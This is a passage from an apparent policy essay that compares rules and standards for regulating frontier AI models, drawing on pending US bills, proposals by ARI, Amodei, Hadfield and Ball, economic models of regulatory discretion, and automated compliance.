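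If ARI's description is right, the government has been practising pre-approval under an unpublished standard. Each company gets an answer about its own model before release, as a bank applicant did from the Comptroller. But by then the company has already paid for training, and no lawyer can tell it beforehand what reviewers will accept. One decision also doesn't help the next company unless officials publish their reasons. Even the Comptroller published a list of considerations. Secret review has some justification when the evidence consists of instructions for an attack, but officials could still publish the level of danger they will tolerate.

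### Bills and proposals in Washington

Two bipartisan drafts appeared in Congress during 2026, and neither had become law by early December. The House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, follows the states' approach. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released it in June as a discussion draft. It would require companies with more than $500m of revenue to publish frameworks covering the same kind of catastrophe as California's law, one causing more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1bn of damage. The maximum penalty would be $1m a day. At that rate, a year-long violation would cost a company at the revenue threshold 73% of its annual revenue, so persistent violations would be far more expensive than under the state laws.

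The draft would also, for three years, override state laws on the development of AI models. According to a document from Trahan's office, the draft would "federalize" the three frontier safety laws, and state attorneys general could still enforce them. ARI's president, Brad Carson, told Roll Call that overriding state law would be a "generational mistake". OpenAI's similar proposal of 2 June, which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) analysed, would write the three state laws into federal law, override state law and strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body.

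In the Senate, Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune, have discussed a proposal that relies much more on a standard. Courtney Rozen of Reuters reported in September (*US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major*, 2026) that it would create a "duty of care" requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a company is taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Somebody would therefore decide what is reasonable sooner than in an ordinary negligence case, which has to wait for harm.

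Under the Senate bill, the government could also block the release of some models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By mid-September, negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests and how much power the government should have. At the end of that month, Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that the talks had stalled. Cruz told them that a committee could not take up the bill until after the November elections. Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute observed in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill from the new Congress would also have to survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation.

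Under ARI's blueprint, by contrast, Congress would fix the list of dangers, and a federal regulator would set minimum requirements for every company's framework and revise them on a regular cycle. Each revision could tighten the requirements or change them technically, but could not lower the safety margin. Government examiners would check whether a company follows its framework and whether the framework meets the federal minimum. Private examiners could later take over part of the first check, with companies paying their fees through a fund run by the regulator. The second check would always stay with the government.

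ARI would keep a standard for emergencies that the regulator failed to foresee. A senior official could halt a model's development or use at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under the Senate proposal as Stan describes it, the company would have to sue to get a block lifted.

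The blueprint also addresses the compute threshold's drift. Its $100m test counts everything a company spends on training in a year, so a company could not escape it by making one run cheaper, as it could have under SB 1047. The regulator would adjust the threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a definition based on capability. The whole scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which would at least force a review of the obsolescence that troubled Fon and Parisi.

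In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and government power to block risky training. He also proposed a rule that would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anyone can apply the waiting period by counting days, and it guarantees evaluators time to work.

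"Much stronger" is the harder part to define. If every release started the clock, OpenAI would have released a successor to each of the first three of its four record-setting models from December 2025 to April 2026 before it could use that model for research. If only a clear gain over the previous model started the clock, none of the last three would have done so, although their small gains added up to a clear one. Drafters would therefore also have to specify which earlier model to compare a new one with.

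## The arguments for standards and for rules at the AI frontier

Drafters could define Amodei's "much stronger" model now, or leave an official to compare two models when the question comes up. Most parts of a frontier AI law present the same choice. The argument for leaving the content until later, and so for a standard, has five premises:

1. Frontier decisions are few.
2. They differ from one another.
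3. Somebody competent can work out what the law should require when a decision comes up.
4. Waiting until then costs little.
5. That person will apply the law faithfully.

The evidence on number and variety only partly supports the argument, since about 15 new models a year come close to the largest and developers look for much the same dangers in all of them. The other three premises need a closer look. Kaplow includes the losses from delay in his formulas, but he assumes that whoever applies the law is competent and honest.

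### Judging a model when it arrives

People can often judge an answer they could not have produced. Schuett and colleagues argue that regulators can likewise assess a company's safety practices much more easily than they can specify them in detail. A developer might submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. An official who could not have designed the safeguards might still notice that the developer had tested them only in English. The official also has evidence that someone drafting a rule two years earlier would have lacked, because the model now exists.

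Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, would leave most of the judging to courts. Since the printing press, legislators have responded to new technologies with wonder, then fear, then statutes. Dickinson argues that these statutes rest on guesses about where the technology is going, favour the large firms that help shape them, and go out of date because agencies find them hard to amend. The general law of negligence, contract and fraud does not depend on such predictions, because judges apply it to cases as they arise.

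Developing the law through lawsuits works better for some harms than for others. Chatbots that defame people will produce plenty of cases, and judges can refine the law with each one. Catastrophes are too rare for that, and the first ruling would come after people had died.

Officials who review models before release avoid that problem but still depend on the developer for evidence. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) contrasts AI with cars and medical devices, which a regulator can buy, take apart and test using published science. Academic and public researchers cannot reproduce the largest models. Governments know about these models largely through what companies have chosen to disclose, and the company seeking approval writes the safety case.

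The same difficulty arises under a rule, which weakens this objection to standards. Suppose a rule forbids releasing any model with more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a major accident. Somebody still has to estimate that chance for each model, and Anthropic and OpenAI have already struggled with a similar question about their own models.

Waiting helps officials estimate the danger of a particular model, but a finished model provides no evidence about how much danger the public should accept. A legislature can decide that as well today as an official can in two years.

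### What developers need to know before they train

Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty because there are only a few of them, and they have millions of customers and market values in the billions. They probably can, but being able to survive a loss, such as the cost of training a model that officials then reject, does not make the loss smaller.

The size of the loss depends on whether the developer would have acted differently if it had known the law sooner. If the law turns out to require a filter that blocks questions about making pathogens, a developer can add one to a finished model within weeks, so it loses little by learning late. If the law turns out to require developers to leave certain virology papers out of the training data, a developer that learns this after training has to start training again. If the law requires a data centre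 that can keep out thieves working for a foreign government, the developer needs to know before it starts building.

An uncertain standard can still produce some of these precautions. Suppose it costs $5m to remove the virology papers before training and $1bn to train the model again. A developer that sees a 1% chance of being required to retrain without the papers will remove them at the start, because the expected cost of leaving them in is $10m. If removing them cost $50m, perhaps because the model would then be worse at medicine, the developer would do so only if it put the chance above 5%. Developers therefore tend to take cheap precautions even when the standard is uncertain, and guidance matters most for precautions that are expensive to take early and more expensive to add later.

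Some of these are also the precautions that experts understand least. Schuett and colleagues would keep requirements about training data abstract for now, because the full range of risks from a dataset is still unclear and a specific requirement might be useless or even harmful. A general rule on training data could therefore be wrong, but a ruling on a finished model would come too late.

A third option is for officials to answer each developer individually before it trains a model. The Food and Drug Administration does something similar when it agrees to the design of a drug trial. An AI regulator could review a developer's plan for filtering its data and commit to accepting a model trained under that plan. The developer would get its answer in time, and the regulator would not have to write a rule for everyone. This works only if the regulator has staff who can judge the plan.

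### When a finished model awaits release

Once a developer has finished a model, nearly everyone involved has a reason to want it released. The company has spent the money, its rivals may release theirs within weeks, and its customers and investors are waiting. Officials may hear from their own government that the country needs the model to stay ahead of another country. If officials have not yet decided how much risk is acceptable, all these people will argue for a lenient limit.

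On the evening before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the coldest temperature at which the rockets' rubber seals had flown. The forecast was much colder. NASA managers objected, and one complained that the eve of a launch was a bad time to make up new launch criteria. The company's managers then withdrew the advice. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died. One of the engineers later testified that they had been expected to prove the launch unsafe, when normally they had to prove it safe.

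If NASA had adopted a 53-degree limit a year earlier, the limit would have been harder to dismiss, since nobody could have called it a last-minute invention. But it might not have been enough to stop the launch. NASA had placed a formal constraint on launches because of damage to the same seals, and its managers had waived it for one flight after another.

Officials can do badly even without pressure, as the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott proved in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). The officials in their model agree on what is good for society and know exactly what their decisions will do. They still get worse results by choosing the best action each time than by following a fixed policy, because people act on what they expect officials to do.

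One of the article's examples is a flood plain where nobody should build houses. If people build there anyway, the government's best response is to protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build, and the government builds the dams. It would have done better with a law against building there. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, society would gain by letting everybody copy it, but a government that always allowed copying would get fewer inventions.

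The reasoning fits in one line. Let S be the benefit to society, x what a developer does before officials review its model, and π the officials' decision. The best policy that officials could fix in advance satisfies, in simplified form,

(effect of π on S) + (effect of x on S) × (effect on x of expecting π) = 0

Officials who decide after the model is finished can no longer change x, so they ignore the second term. Their choice matches the best policy only if expectations do not affect what developers do, or if what developers do makes no difference to society.

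Suppose a planned model is worth $1bn to its developer and users. For $100m, the developer can build in a protection during training that removes the danger. Without it, the finished model would cause an expected $600m of harm, mostly to other people, and the danger would be too expensive to remove afterwards. An official who weighs the finished model fairly will approve it, since $1bn is more than $600m. The developer knows this and leaves out the protection, so society gains $400m. If the developer had been certain that no unprotected model would get approval, it would have built in the protection, and society would have gained $900m.

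Society lost $500m even though the official made no mistake and gave in to nobody. The loss arises only when the expected harm falls in a middle range. If the expected harm exceeded $1bn, the official would refuse the model, and the developer would foresee that and pay for the protection. In this example, discretion works well against dangers that everybody recognises as enormous. But estimates of the danger vary widely, and a developer can expect the lower ones to prevail in the argument over its finished model.

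Kydland and Prescott use "rule" for any policy that officials will not abandon later, whatever its wording. A rule in Kaplow's sense, with its content worked out in advance, keeps officials to a policy only if they also find it hard to change or waive. That difficulty also makes it harder for lawmakers to correct mistakes in the rule.

Lawmakers can get most of the advantages of both fixed and adjustable limits by letting officials amend a limit at any time, but only for models whose training has not yet begun. Officials could then correct a bad limit, and nobody with a finished model would gain from lobbying to change it. California's law does almost the opposite, because it lets a company loosen its own safety promises after it has finished a model.

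The same idea matters in bank regulation, one of three fields where Money and Banking's primer *Time Consistency* traces its influence. If a government always rescues failing banks because a rescue is the best choice at that point, banks have a reason to take more risk.

### A wrong line also binds

A rule that officials cannot easily bend does harm when it is wrong, and drafters of AI rules have already set thresholds in the wrong place. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that many compute thresholds predate reasoning models such as o1 and R1 and would have missed some of them, although they were plainly at the frontier. Ball adds that developers now change their models' weights almost weekly, so a rule that defines "the model" may not work as intended even if its compute threshold is right.

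Nuclear power in the United States shows that even expert regulators can get rules wrong. According to Schuett and colleagues, regulators began with specific requirements meant to keep the risk of a meltdown acceptable. The requirements did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and the industry found them too burdensome. From the 1990s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission relied more on principles. The nuclear regulators had started with more expertise than the industry because the military had developed the technology. AI regulators are starting with less expertise, so their first rules are likely to be worse.

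The companies on either side of a line have most of the knowledge needed to draw it. Mahoney and Sanchirico (2004), in *General and Specific Legal Rules*, analyse what happens when a regulator depends on firms for information and believes what they say. In their model, each firm knows what an extra unit of care would cost it. That unit is worth 1 to society, but almost all of the benefit goes to others.

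If the regulator writes a separate requirement for each firm, nobody else finds it worthwhile to lobby over that requirement. The firm argues for less care, and the regulator agrees. If one requirement covers every firm, a firm that lobbies for a weaker one also weakens everybody else's, so it pushes less hard. With many firms, the average gain per firm from using a single requirement is

a(1 − a) − v

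where a is the average cost of a unit of care and v is the variance of that cost, a measure of how much firms differ. If care costs every firm 0.5, a single requirement is better by 0.25 per firm. If it costs half of them 0.1 and the other half 1.5, separate requirements are better by 0.33, because a single one fits both groups badly.

The result suggests caution about letting each AI company write its own safety framework, which is the extreme case of a separate requirement for each firm. But a single requirement for all frontier developers would not necessarily remove the bias. It would do so only if each firm benefits from the others' care, and a handful of developers in the same business may all want a lenient requirement. Lobbying would probably be more balanced if the requirement also covered chemical plants and virus laboratories, but it would then have to be very general, like the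 law that Dickinson defends.

Hadfield would give the government more information before it sets any limits. Developers would have to register their most advanced models and tell the government, in confidence, how much computing and data they used, what tests they ran and what they know about the dangers. They would not have to meet any safety standard. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, so officials could stop its use quickly by suspending the registration. If one developer reported a dangerous ability that its rivals had never tested for, officials would learn of it before the rivals did and could act on all the registered models at once. Hadfield found no registration system of this kind for AI in the United States.

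Ball would instead let private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, decide what good practice is. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined and met a body's requirements would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Several bodies would compete, and each could revise its requirements faster than a legislature could. Developers may pick the least demanding body, and Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this. These safeguards would have to work well, because certified developers would no longer face the lawsuits that might otherwise make them careful.

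### Principles first, then rules

Schuett and colleagues want the law to begin mostly with principles. Lawmakers would first require developers to keep risks at an acceptable level. Regulators and independent experts would closely supervise how each company did this, and the government would quickly build its own expertise. Some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices. As good practices emerged and regulators learned to recognise them, more of the law would take the form of rules.

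The proposal depends on seven assumptions that its authors state openly:

- Experts understand the risks poorly, and the risks change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are in the best position to invent better ones.
- Developers' interests differ from the public's.
- Regulators lack expertise and information.
- They can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules.
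- Developers can cope with uncertainty.

If some of these are wrong, the authors say, a law with more rules may be better.

Close supervision is essential because developers have a conflict of interest. They can interpret a vague principle in their own favour, or comply with a detailed rule on paper without serving its purpose. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which problem is worse. Supervision is their answer to both, but it relies on officials who are willing to refuse a developer with a finished model ready to release. They warn that the industry may capture regulators, though their list of assumptions does not include this willingness.

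Governments have followed parts of this advice since 2024. The European Union came closest to following all of it, but the drafters of its Code of Practice added much of the detail before any supervisor had applied the AI Act's duties, so the detail came more from negotiation than from experience. The three state laws left out the principle that safety plans must be good enough. According to ARI, federal officials have supervised releases without publishing a principle for developers to follow.

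The assumptions have held up unevenly. The risks are still poorly understood and there are still only a few frontier developers, but some safety practices are less new than they were. By the paper's own reasoning, the similar thresholds that Anthropic and OpenAI set for AI help with biological weapons may be ready to become a rule.

Developers may also value certainty more than the proposal assumes. OpenAI's request for a single federal law is weak evidence of this, because OpenAI may want lighter or more uniform duties as much as it wants guidance.

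### When software does the legal work

AI may change the costs on which the comparison depends. In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Casey and Niblett (2017) predicted that AI would make it unnecessary to choose between the two. Lawmakers would state a goal, and software would turn it into a vast catalogue of specific commands, called micro-directives. A person facing a legal choice would receive the command that applied, which would be as clear as a rule and as closely fitted to the facts as a standard. As a rough analogy, a yield sign is a standard, a stop sign is a clumsy rule, and a traffic light that responds to the cars around it is an early micro-directive.

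By contrast, Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* predicts that computing will make standards more attractive, because better legal search and prediction make it easier to tell how a court will apply a standard. People can then benefit from the standard's ability to adapt to new facts.

The two predictions differ because they concern different costs. The dry cleaner example shows how much the difference matters. The table starts with the case where every firm buys advice and courts do not follow precedent, then changes one thing at a time.

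| What AI makes cheaper | Extra cost of writing the rule | Extra advice cost per firm under the standard | Extra enforcement cost per firm under the standard | Break-even number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2m | $10,000 | $1,000 | about 182 |
| Writing the rule, by 90% | $0.2m | $10,000 | $1,000 | about 18 |
| Advice on the standard, down to the price of advice on the rule | $2m | none | $1,000 | 2,000 |
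| Everything, by 90% | $0.2m | $1,000 | $100 | about 182 |

Cheaper drafting favours rules, while standards benefit when it becomes cheaper to predict how they will be applied. If every cost falls by the same proportion, the break-even number of firms does not change, but society loses less from a wrong choice. With 1,000 firms, a tenfold fall in costs would cut the loss from wrongly choosing the standard from $9m to $0.9m. Cheaper advice would also be bought by some firms that used to go without it. A firm that values advice on the standard at $3,000 will buy it once it costs $1,500, and the break-even number for such firms then drops from 2,000 to about 182.

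At the frontier, much of the expense is finding out what a model can do, and lawyers' fees are a small part. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) consider which compliance tasks AI could take over. It could run safety tests, attack another model to find its weaknesses, watch for security incidents, write the required reports and correspond with regulators. It could help much less with tests that need human participants, and it could not shorten a fixed waiting period, such as Amodei's 60 to 90 days.

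Cheaper testing would make it more practical to review models individually. In the ten-decision example, where a full review cost $50m, reviewing every version of a model was cheaper than requiring a safeguard on all of them only if there were five or fewer. At $5m a review, it would be cheaper for up to 53 versions, enough to cover a year of weekly updates.

AI could also reduce the cost of writing rules and keeping them current. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that regulators could use AI to draft many versions of a rule and get detailed responses to each from companies' own AI systems. A company could also ask a regulator's AI system how the law applied to a plan and get an answer almost at once. That would reduce advice costs under both rules and standards, and would help developers most if they could ask before training. AI would not settle disagreements among legislators about how much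 risk to accept, the part of promulgation cost that has held up most frontier bills.

O'Keefe and Frazier use the falling costs to answer people who think it is too early to regulate. They argue that Congress could pass a law now with an "automatability trigger", so that it takes effect only when AI can do most of the work of complying with it. Their example is a law against exporting, without permission, the weights of a model that would greatly help an amateur to engineer a pathogen. It would come into force one month after the commerce secretary found that an automated test could identify such models. The test would have to wrongly clear no more than 1% of the dangerous models, wrongly flag no more than 1% of the others and cost no more than $10,000 per model. All these figures are placeholders.

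The condition protects small companies from expensive compliance, since the law would not apply to anyone until compliance was cheap. But O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that models may develop the dangerous ability before a test for it exists. A criminal could also use the test as a training signal to make a model better at what the law forbids.

Even a 1% error rate may be too high. If the expected harm from each dangerous model were $50bn, using a test that wrongly cleared 1% of them would still be cheaper than putting the $300m safeguard on all ten models. At $500bn it would not be, because the harm from missed models would average about $500m per model tested.

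The full version of Casey and Niblett's prediction fits frontier AI badly, largely for reasons given in their own *A Framework for the New Personalization of Law* (2019). Software can work out specific commands only if lawmakers state the goal precisely. An algorithm designed only to minimise car accidents would set every speed limit at zero, and one designed only to prevent AI disasters would similarly forbid every release. Legislators would have to say how much medical progress justifies a given chance of a disaster, and they have avoided putting numbers on such questions.

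The software also needs data, and governments have records of millions of car journeys and accidents but none of AI-assisted pandemics. *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* objects more generally that computer code removes the ambiguity and flexibility that legal language often relies on. It predicts that most efforts to rewrite law as code will fail, just as attempts to replace every standard with rules have failed.

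AI could also widen the gap between developers and officials. If a developer prepares its safety case with its strongest unreleased model and officials check that case with an older one, the developer gains an advantage that the cost formulas do not include.

### Dividing the law into parts

A legislature can choose between a rule and a standard separately for each requirement, as Schuett and colleagues recommend. They also recommend deciding who should add the detail. A statute might require adequate security, a regulator might say which attackers a company must be able to keep out, and a standards body might describe suitable methods. Detail that needs frequent revision should be left to whichever of these bodies can revise it most easily.

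The arguments above favor settling a requirement in advance when the same answer suits every developer, so that one inquiry replaces many; when developers need the answer before making a choice that is hard to reverse; or when officials will face strong pressure if they leave the question until a model is finished. They favor leaving it open when the answer depends on the particular model or when nobody yet knows enough to write it down.

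| Element | When to settle it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies the law covers | In advance, with regular updates | Companies need to know before they train |
| What to report, and by when | In advance | The same answer suits every developer |
| Which dangers to look for | In advance, with power to add more | Developers already look for much the same ones |
| How much danger is acceptable | In advance | Waiting brings no better answer and more pressure |
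| What happens if tests are inconclusive | In advance | Pressure is greatest when the evidence is unclear |
| Security of model weights | Goal in advance, methods later | Data centres take years to build, but attackers change their methods |
| Filtering of training data | For each model, before training | Mistakes are expensive to reverse and experts know too little for a general rule |
| Which tests to use | For each model | Abilities and the ways of finding them change quickly |
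| Safeguards against misuse | Required result in advance, methods later | Better techniques keep appearing |
| Emergency orders to stop using a model | When the emergency occurs | Nobody can list every emergency beforehand |

Schuett and colleagues support several of these choices. They think lawmakers can already specify what developers should report. For misuse, they suggest that standards bodies set a result, such as a given level of resistance to users who try to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, and let each developer choose how to reach it. They are less supportive of the table's suggestion to fix an acceptable level of danger early, since they would begin with a principle and let supervisors interpret it.

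A rule may be most needed when tests are inconclusive, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's were. Both companies chose to treat the model as dangerous. A law could make that choice compulsory, so that a developer would have to show that its model was safe enough and officials would never have to prove it unsafe, as the *Challenger* engineers had to do with the launch. Such a rule would take little work to write and needs no forecast about technology. The burden would come later, when developers had to put safeguards on harmless models that nobody could prove harmless, and it will be heavy if tests stay as uncertain as they were in 2025.

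If a law fixes the acceptable level of danger but leaves the tests open, an official who cannot move the limit can still accept an easier test. Suppose a developer runs five tests of whether its model helps a novice make a pathogen, and the model passes three. The developer will argue that those three are the reliable ones. The official could prevent this by agreeing with the developer, before training ends, which tests will count and what score will pass. Each model would still get tests that suited it, but nobody could choose them after seeing the results.
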